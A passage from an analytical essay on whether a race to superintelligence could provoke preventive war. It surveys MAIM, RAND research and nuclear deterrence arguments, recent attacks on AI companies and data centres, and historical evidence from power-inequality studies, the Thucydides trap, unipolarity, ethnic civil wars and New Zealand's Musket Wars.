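Progress could also be too fast for anyone to react. Suppose full automation leads to superintelligence in six months. If spies notice after two months and their government takes another month to decide, it has three months left to try the milder measures. If the transition takes only three weeks, superintelligence arrives before the spies report. Hendrycks and Khoja said most forecasts put the transition at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if those forecasts were wrong. Arnold was less confident, because both governments know a very fast breakthrough is possible and may attack early to be safe.

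The leader can try to protect itself, but protection removes rivals' milder options first and may leave them only violent ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warned that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja thought that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it had lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

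### Why RAND researchers expect no war

RAND, an American policy research institute, has published much of the sceptical work. Four of its researchers wrote *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025. One of them, Karl Mueller, explained his doubts in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a book RAND produced with the University of Pennsylvania.

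Mueller pointed out that for a war to start, there must be a motive and deterrence must fail. States and leaders have always disliked one another, yet wars between states are rare, especially since 1945. Great powers are the easiest to deter, because the harm a war between them would do is so obvious. He saw no reason for disputes about AI to be different unless leaders came to believe that AI had made the world much more dangerous.

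China may not want to stop the United States. Mueller suggested it might let the Americans pay for the first breakthroughs and then copy them, expecting to make better use of them. An attack would destroy research that China hoped to steal. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could probably steal a leading model and keep up that way. Theft gives a rival much of what it would want from a strike, with less risk of war.

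Open models have stayed within months of the best closed ones in 2026, which gives some support to this view. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, called this a "rubber-band" pattern and expected it to give most countries enough AI without a frontier industry of their own. But he also thought the United States and China really were in a race that the first to finish would win, and those are the two governments most able to attack each other. The pattern also depends on whether the leading companies can stop others from copying their models.

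In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, doubted that the decisive moment would ever come. He expected superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields. Biology and strategic decision-making may be too complicated for even a brilliant AI to master quickly, and discoveries take years to become products or weapons. Most reports on Chinese official thinking suggest that China's experts also expect a gradual contest, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr also thought an attack would be impractical, because there are hundreds of targets and he believed neither country could hit them all without nuclear weapons.

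Mazarr forecasts a gradual transition. The faster progress that METR found makes this forecast slightly less reliable, because each month of lead matters more when progress is faster. His argument about the number of targets is stronger, because it holds even if he is wrong about speed.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared three ways AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. If so, the leader is more likely to strike first than those behind.

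### What leaders believe

Mueller stressed that governments act on their beliefs about AI, and that those beliefs may be wrong. In the same book, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warned that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival could soon neutralise its nuclear weapons. He wanted common safety standards and inspections because he thought the speed of the race was dangerous. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, was more worried about a long period in which nobody knows how far the others have got. She argued that a faster, more open race could be safer because it would end the uncertainty sooner.

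Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but a country that is rushing has good reasons to hide what it is doing. A fast, secret race would combine the danger that worries her with the one that worries Brundage.

The importance of belief creates a problem for people who think AI will be extremely powerful. Telling governments how much AI could change the world may help them prepare, but may also convince them that losing the race would be unbearable. The newsletter Import AI discussed this problem in connection with a later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Mueller advised the leading country not to exaggerate AI's military potential, but admitted that its government would have trouble following this advice because AI companies attract investors by promising enormous changes.

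By 2026 RAND's researchers were mostly recommending ways to survive the transition. Mazarr proposed a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and make their computing and infrastructure harder to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise urged the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argued that a country that loses the early race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later, which gives it a reason to keep competing peacefully. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) used game theory to show that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could make cooperation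 worthwhile.

These proposals conflict with MAIM over how easy AI projects should be to damage. Hendrycks and his co-authors want them to stay vulnerable so that no rival ever feels helpless, while Mazarr wants them to be hard to damage so that no rival is tempted to try. Each approach suits a different kind of rival. Protecting the data centres should stop a confident rival that is looking for an easy way to gain ground, but it may convince a desperate one that war is its only option.

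Mueller recommended measures that help in both cases. One is the ability to identify who carried out a secret attack, because a rival that expects to stay anonymous has little fear of punishment. Another is backup sites, because they cannot hurt anyone, though a desperate rival might still find them alarming.

### Whether AI could cancel nuclear retaliation

A country that can destroy its enemy's cities even after losing every battle is hard to conquer, even if it is far behind in other ways. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If AI leaves this protection intact, a nuclear-armed rival can fall behind without risking conquest, so it has much less reason to strike first.

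Hendrycks and Khoja thought AI might remove the protection. A country with the only superintelligence might invent better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, and use them faster than anyone could respond. It could then destroy its rivals without being destroyed in turn.

Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why a declining side might attack, disagreed in his chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues. He argued that the leader would have to either destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them or build an almost perfect defence against them. Destroying them would require finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores, and hitting them at nearly the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work on the first attempt, since nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions.

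A leader trying to disarm a nuclear rival would need to destroy every weapon, because a single survivor could destroy a city. Suppose the rival has 100 nuclear weapons and the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The leader's chance of destroying them all is only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per weapon, it rises to 90 percent, which still leaves one chance in ten of losing at least one city. The leader's odds would be better if the weapons shared a weakness, such as a single command network, and Fearon accepted that AI might find new ways to disrupt one. But he thought that such damage would usually be temporary, and that a worried state could disconnect its most important systems from outside networks.

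He was just as doubtful about a perfect defence. The rival can add decoys, build missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its weapons another way. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences. Such countermeasures don't require AI as good as the leader's.

Fearon objected to arguments that assume a future AI could do anything, since no policy could protect people from a machine with unlimited powers. He listed some limits that would apply however intelligent the AI was, such as being unable to break the laws of physics or to predict where a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. He admitted that his argument would fail if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, but thought nuclear weapons would then be a minor part of the problem.

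Fearon's argument is convincing about invasion, which is what governments fear most, but weaker about other ways of losing. A country could keep its borders and its missiles while its economy became irrelevant, and Fearon accepted that a country with better AI might win disputes over territory that its opponent did not consider vital. The argument also applies only to states that have nuclear weapons.

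In a 2018 World Economic Forum article, Edward Geist, a nuclear specialist at RAND, warned that if a system could watch everything, a country might believe it could lose its weapons in a surprise attack, even if nobody could carry one out. That country might then act hastily. Geist later argued that the calculations needed for a successful disarming strike may be beyond any computer. Fearon thought that states would respond mainly by building more weapons and hiding them better, though he acknowledged that such an arms race has dangers of its own.

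If the leader has nuclear weapons, they also protect it from attack. Wildeford and Delaney noted that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They thought Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A rival with a reliable deterrent may therefore doubt that it needs to strike, or that it could bear the retaliation if it did.

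### Attackers who are not states

Sandberg worried less about governments than about a few people with a terrible weapon. The four beliefs matter much less to whether such people attack. A lone attacker may act out of anger, without expecting to stop anybody. He may not care whether he survives, and he has no cities for the leader to threaten.

Fearon considered attacks by individuals using advanced AI a more likely danger than an AI-driven war between great powers. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he wrote, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Producing and spreading a biological weapon on a large scale is still difficult, even for people who know how to make the agent, and gives the authorities more chances to catch them. A pathogen that spread by itself would remove much of this obstacle. Mazarr also expected the main danger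 to come from a series of separate threats, such as attacks on infrastructure, that no strike on a rival's data centres would prevent.

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 on AI companies and people connected with them were far cruder. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a man who had been involved with the protest group Stop AI allegedly expressed interest in harming its staff. The group said he was no longer a member and that it was committed to non-violence. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. The fire at the house damaged a gate and injured nobody. Prosecutors said the man they charged had been carrying a document about the danger of AI to humanity.

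Some attackers had a more local grievance. Earlier that month, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a new data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". The councillor and his young son were at home but unhurt.

A state caused the most serious physical damage. In March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Cloud services in the region failed, and banks and other businesses lost access to their systems. Iranian media linked the Bahrain attack to the role of such centres in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. According to Späth, American planners had used software that included Anthropic's Claude to help select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. But Iran was already at war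 and was not trying to stop an American company from reaching superintelligence.

None of these attacks came close to threatening the survival of a leading company, let alone the United States. A petrol bomb can kill a chief executive, but the company would still have its models, staff and computers. Amazon lost some capacity in one region but kept the rest of its worldwide network. The man accused of attacking Altman's house resembles the people Sandberg had in mind, because he apparently acted out of fear of what the leaders were building. But he had only a petrol bomb, and Sandberg's argument requires somebody like him to have a weapon that could destroy a civilisation.

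## What past inequalities of power led to

Nobody in history has been as far ahead of everyone else as the leader in Sandberg's argument might become. But strong states have lived beside weak ones for centuries, rich and poor ethnic groups have shared countries, and people with guns have met people without them. Researchers have found that very unequal states seldom fight each other, yet some of the most unequal encounters on record ended in conquest or enslavement. These findings seem to conflict partly because most of the statistics leave those encounters out.

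### Equal and unequal states

Scholars disagree about whether unequal power makes war between states more or less likely. Many realists think peace requires a balance of power. They reason that if one country is far stronger than the rest, nobody can stop it from imposing its will on them, and this leads to war (Williams, *The Balance of Power and War*). Other scholars expect more wars between equals. A weak state has little reason to start a war it is sure to lose, and a strong one can usually get its way by threats, but two states of similar strength may each expect to win.

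*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992) examined which conditions made war more likely between pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, using all pairs in that period. In order of importance, a pair was most likely to go to war if the two states shared a border, had no alliance, lacked advanced economies, were not democracies, had no overwhelming difference in power, and included a major power. A very large difference in power therefore went with less war, but it ranked fifth of the six conditions and was a much weaker predictor than whether the states were neighbours.

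A state can also become more dangerous by growing, even if unequal pairs of states are safer on average. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, argued that large and powerful countries have more means and stronger reasons to fight. Unequal pairs seemed less likely to fight in his data too. But when one country gains power and its neighbour doesn't, as when a leader pulls away from the rest, the growth itself raises the risk, and Hegre found that this increase outweighed the reduction from inequality. For instance, if growth tripled the risk and the resulting inequality cut it by a third, the risk would still double.

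Gibler (2017) doubted that equality of power causes conflict in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*. New states tend to appear in clusters, as in South America in the 1820s and Africa around 1960. Neighbours in a cluster develop under similar conditions, so they are often about equally strong, and they may have new borders to quarrel over. When Gibler accounted for how states had entered the international system, the link between equality and military disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He found no link between equality and war either. He observed that differences in states' capabilities hardly change over time, so these data contain few examples of one state rapidly pulling away from another.

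*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reported that researchers still had no consensus on whether equality or inequality of power leads to more disputes, and argued that they had neglected how a state's strength fades with distance from home.

These studies may also measure the wrong kind of power. Many use an index that averages a state's share of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, energy use, population and city dwellers. By 2007 this index ranked China above the United States, although the US armed forces were far stronger. A group with the only superintelligence would score no higher on the index until its AI had produced more steel, energy or soldiers.

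Even with a perfect measure of power, a count of wars would miss cases in which the weaker side gives in without fighting. In June 1940 the Soviet Union sent ultimatums to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Their governments accepted without a war, and by August the Soviet Union had annexed all three. The low rate of war between very unequal states is therefore reassuring about violence, but much less so about whether weak states keep their independence.

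### Rising and ruling powers

The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on "the rise of Athens and the fear that this instilled in Sparta". The political scientist Graham Allison named this danger the Thucydides trap and led a Harvard project to find other examples. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases from the past five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The four exceptions are Spain overtaking Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the United States overtaking Britain in the early twentieth, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990.

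Twelve of Allison's 16 cases, or 75 percent, ended in war. If the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 48 and 93 percent, but they are not. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, faulted the list for unclear definitions, omitted variables and selection bias. Selection bias is likely because a shift in power that ends in a great war is easier to notice than one that ends peacefully. If Allison missed 24 peaceful cases, the real rate would be 12 in 40, or 30 percent. Hanania noted that Allison acknowledged the data set might be too small for statistics, and the project's *Resources and Methodology* page described it as a work in progress.

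The definitions matter because many of the rivalries lasted for decades. If two great powers had a 2 percent chance of going to war in any year, their chance of at least one war would be 64 percent over 50 years and 76 percent over 70. Allison's rate may be no higher than the rate for any pair of great powers watched for that long. His list contains no pairs in which neither power was rising, so it cannot be used to test this.

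*Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap* divided Allison's 16 cases by whether alliances were involved. Nine of the ten cases with alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without. Sixteen cases are too few to prove that alliances caused the wars, but alliances fit the record at least as well as Allison's explanation does. *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* adds that writers on the trap have trouble measuring power and do not explain clearly enough how changes in power lead to war.

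Allison's cases also concern a weaker power catching up with a ruling one. The ruling power has to decide whether to fight while it is still ahead, and it usually has a good chance of winning. In Sandberg's argument, the leader pulls away from people who are already weaker. Those people have the same reason to fight early, but they are less likely to win.

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is closer to Sandberg's case, although Allison lists Japan as the rising power. The American economy was more than five times as large as Japan's, and in July 1940 Congress had voted to expand the navy by about 70 percent. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet was roughly 70 percent as strong as the American fleet in late 1941, and would be about 50 percent as strong in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Japan had also bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the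 supply in the summer of 1941.

In 1941, many Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war against the United States. They attacked because they expected to be even weaker later, and they hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to accept a settlement. Japan surrendered less than four years later. One case is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows that a government may attack a much stronger country even when it will probably lose. Withholding supplies can also backfire. The United States meant its oil embargo to restrain Japan, but the embargo pushed Japanese leaders to act before their navy ran out of fuel.

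### One dominant power

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no equal. Political scientists call a world with one great power unipolar. Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that this situation would be lasting and peaceful. No other state could win a struggle for world leadership, so none would start one. The United States could also discourage quarrels between other states, since whichever side it joined would almost certainly win. Weaker states would do better to cooperate with it than oppose it. Wohlforth thought the main threat to this peace was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs.

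Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, agreed that a single great power would have no other great power to fight, but thought it would often fight weaker states. A weak state that distrusts the only great power cannot ask another for protection, as it could if there were two. It may arm itself in case the leader attacks, or make a small change in its own favour and hope that the leader won't mind. A leader that wants to keep everything as it is may go to war to stop either. If the leader instead withdraws from a region, the states there may fight one another.

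Monteiro supported this with a count of wars between states. He measured time in great-power years, so a single year with five great powers counts as five. The last column of the table uses his numbers but counts each calendar year only once:

| Period | Share of great-power years spent at war | Wars involving great powers, per 100 great-power years | Wars involving great powers, per 100 calendar years |
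|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, several great powers | 18% | 4.2 | 25 |
| 1946–1989, two great powers | 16% | 3.4 | 7 |
| 1990–2011, one great power | 59% | 18.2 | 18 |

Monteiro's 59 percent is 13 years out of 22, in which the United States fought over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, called this measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He argued that the unipolar period was the most peaceful ever by every other measure, including the number of wars, the number of people killed and the chance that any given state was at war. He pointed out that well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from long campaigns against insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. By then both countries had governments that accepted American help, so a theory about wars between states does not obviously explain these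 campaigns.

The last column of the table supports part of each argument. Wars involving a great power began more often between 1816 and 1945 than after 1990, because there were more great powers to start them. But each great power fought less often than the United States did after 1990. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It modelled American interventions over time, allowing for the effect of earlier ones, and found that they became significantly more frequent after 1990. It suggested that being the only great power might draw a state into more disputes without making the whole world more violent.

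For those behind, the ability to deter the leader mattered most. Monteiro classed the other nuclear powers, even North Korea, as able to deter the United States, which fought all four of its wars against states without nuclear weapons. Its later attacks on Iran were also against a state without them. This fits Fearon's view that nuclear weapons can protect a country that is far behind in other ways.

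Monteiro wrote that his theory would no longer apply if the leader became strong enough to dictate the foreign policy of every other state. The American example is therefore weak evidence about a leader with a decisive strategic advantage. It is more useful for understanding the period before a leader gains that advantage, when it might fight a series of small wars against states that nobody will protect.

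### Rich and poor groups in one country

Ethnic groups within a country share a government and usually an army, so they cannot avoid each other as easily as distant states can. For years, large statistical studies found no connection between inequality and civil war. Most of them measured inequality between individuals with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all the income. In *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014) argued that this measure misses the inequalities that make groups fight. A country where every ethnic group has both rich and poor members can have the same coefficient as a country where one group is rich and the other is poor, but only in the second country does one group have an economic reason to resent the other.

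Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, measured economic inequality between ethnic groups by laying maps of where the groups lived over a map of economic output in 1990. They recorded which groups took part in a new civil war between 1991 and 2005. Their main analysis covers groups of at least 500,000 people and includes 3,967 group-years (one group observed for one year) and 42 outbreaks of war, so the average group's risk was about 1 percent a year.

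They measured inequality as (log(*g*/*G*))², where *g* is output per person in the group's territory and *G* is the country's average. The measure is zero for a group at the average and rises equally for richer and poorer groups. The estimated coefficient is 1.73, with a standard error of 0.26. Allowing for the other factors in the model, that gives:

| Output per person compared with the country's average | Odds of civil war compared with a group at the average |
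|---|---|
| The same | 1 |
| 1.5 times as high, or two-thirds | 1.3 times |
| Twice as high, or half | 2.3 times |
| Three times as high, or a third | 8.1 times |

Being shut out of government raised the odds by a further factor of about 3.2. The two effects were separate, so a group's poverty or wealth mattered even when it had a share of power.

Both rich and poor groups fought the central government in Yugoslavia. The Slovenes, among its richest peoples, did so in 1991, and the Albanians of Kosovo, among its poorest, did so in 1998. Poor groups may want to leave because they feel that the state neglects them, and rich groups because they feel that they are subsidizing everyone else. Slovenia's war lasted ten days and killed fewer than 100 people, but much bloodier wars followed in Croatia and Bosnia. A leading group that hoped to separate from the rest of humanity might likewise have to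 fight people who wanted to stop it from leaving.

A group's size mattered as well as its wealth. Cederman and colleagues expected medium-sized groups to rebel most, because small ones have no chance of winning and large ones can often get concessions without fighting. In one version of their analysis, the risk was highest for excluded groups that made up about 37 percent of the combined population of the group and those in power. Their odds were about 2.7 times those of a tiny group. This estimate is less reliable than the main one, but it suggests that people who fall hopelessly far behind may resent the leader without fighting it.

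The main result held up in several checks, including extending the period back to 1946 and removing the most extreme groups, but it rests on only 42 outbreaks. The method works only for groups with their own territory, so it cannot measure the difference between Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda, who lived side by side. It also mainly explains wars over territory, and less so wars over who runs the country.

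The inequalities were small by Sandberg's standards. The poorest group in the main sample had about a sixth of its country's average output per person, and the richest had 3.3 times the average. If the formula still worked for a group 100 times richer than the average, its odds of war would be nearly ten thousand trillion times those of an average group, which is absurd. The relationship must level off or reverse at some unknown point beyond the range that Cederman and colleagues could observe.

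### Conquest

Studies of pairs of states mostly leave out the widest gaps in power on record, those between European empires and the peoples they conquered. The Correlates of War data set, which Monteiro used, lists wars between states separately from wars that states fought against outside peoples it does not count as states. Before 1920, it generally counted a country as a state only if it had at least 500,000 people and both Britain and France kept diplomats there. This rule excludes most of the African kingdoms, Native American nations and Pacific peoples that Europeans fought.

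At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese in a morning and lost about 50 of its own men. The usual statistics on pairs of states don't include the battle, so it doesn't affect the finding that very unequal states seldom fight. Those statistics include an unequal pair only if the weaker side was strong, useful or lucky enough for the great powers to recognise it as a state, so they leave out weak peoples who had already lost their independence.

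Some peoples kept their independence by acquiring the leader's weapons in time. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Japan, which had opened its ports under threat from American warships in the 1850s, built a modern army and navy within a few decades. Both had large populations, governments able to organise the effort, and some years to do it.

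### The Musket Wars

Some Māori tribes in New Zealand got guns earlier than others, which gave them a large but temporary lead. The fighting that followed, known as the Musket Wars, began in about 1807, lasted into the 1840s, and was worst in the 1820s and early 1830s.

Ngāpuhi, a people of the far north, obtained muskets first because European whalers and traders called at the Bay of Islands, in their territory. At first they had too few muskets, which were slow to reload, to gain a decisive advantage. When a Ngāpuhi force first tried to use them, in 1807 or 1808, a neighbouring people, Ngāti Whātua, ambushed it and defeated it by rushing in while the men were reloading. Two brothers of Hongi Hika, later the best-known Ngāpuhi war leader, died there.

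Hongi Hika travelled to England in 1820 to get more muskets, and came home by way of Sydney in July 1821 with several hundred. That September about 2,000 Ngāpuhi warriors with roughly 1,000 muskets attacked tribes around what are now Auckland and Thames. In 1822 they attacked the Waikato people at Mātakitaki. Many of the defenders had never faced guns, and many were crushed to death in a ditch as they fled. In 1823 the Ngāpuhi dragged their canoes overland to Lake Rotorua to reach a people who had taken refuge on an island.

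For a few years Ngāpuhi used their lead to extend it, as Sandberg's neighbour did. They put captives to work growing potatoes and preparing flax, which they sold to European traders for more muskets. Potatoes also fed war parties on longer journeys. But the traders would sell to anyone who could pay, and tribes without guns worked desperately to produce enough flax to buy some. Ngāpuhi could not stop muskets from spreading to other tribes because they did not make the guns or control all the harbours where Europeans traded.

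By the early 1830s most Māori tribes had muskets. They had also redesigned their fortified villages, adding trenches and earth banks that protected defenders from gunfire. Attacks became more dangerous and less decisive, and Ngāpuhi expeditions against Tauranga in the early 1830s achieved little. The fighting died down later in the decade. The more equal spread of weapons was probably one reason, but people were also exhausted, and many were converting to Christianity.

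Historians often estimate that about 20,000 people died, out of a Māori population of perhaps 100,000 before the wars. Nobody kept a count, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The fighting also drove many thousands of people from their land or into slavery.

The historian Angela Ballara argued in *Taua* (2003) that Māori fought the wars for the reasons they always had, above all *utu*, the duty to repay an injury or insult. Muskets let a tribe settle old scores it had previously been too weak to settle. In 1825 Ngāpuhi took revenge on Ngāti Whātua for the ambush some 18 years earlier. The tribe that was ahead was usually the attacker, and it had little need to fear the people it attacked. Ngāpuhi had old defeats to avenge and could profit from captives, whereas Sandberg expected a safe leader to have no strong motive to destroy those behind.

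The advantage in muskets also harmed people outside the original quarrels. Stronger neighbours with muskets had pushed two Taranaki tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, out of their homeland. In 1835 about 900 of their members sailed to the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, with muskets of their own. The Moriori who lived there had outlawed killing centuries before. They met to discuss whether to fight while they still outnumbered the newcomers, but decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The newcomers killed about 300 of the roughly 1,700 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left.

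The Moriori could have attacked first but chose not to, so their fate is the strongest evidence here that being harmless does not keep a people safe. Fighting might not have saved them either, since the newcomers had guns and long experience of war.

Most peoples in the Musket Wars could catch up within about 20 years, because muskets were simple machines that foreigners were eager to sell. With AI, sellers might refuse to deal with groups that are behind, or the technology might improve faster than those groups can copy it. The Musket Wars are therefore better evidence about how people behave when an advantage is temporary than about what happens when the gap keeps growing.

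Britain promised to respect Māori ownership of land when it was weak in New Zealand, and broke that promise after it grew stronger. When it signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs in 1840, only about 2,000 Europeans lived there, and the treaty's English text promised Māori undisturbed possession of their lands. By about 1860 the settlers outnumbered Māori. In 1863 the government invaded the Waikato with thousands of British soldiers, and afterwards it confiscated more than a million hectares of land there and elsewhere, though it later returned some. Māori won some battles. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 defenders in deep trenches drove back an assault by a British force of some 1,700. But although Māori had guns to match the settlers', they had fewer people and a smaller economy, and they could not replace their losses as Britain could.
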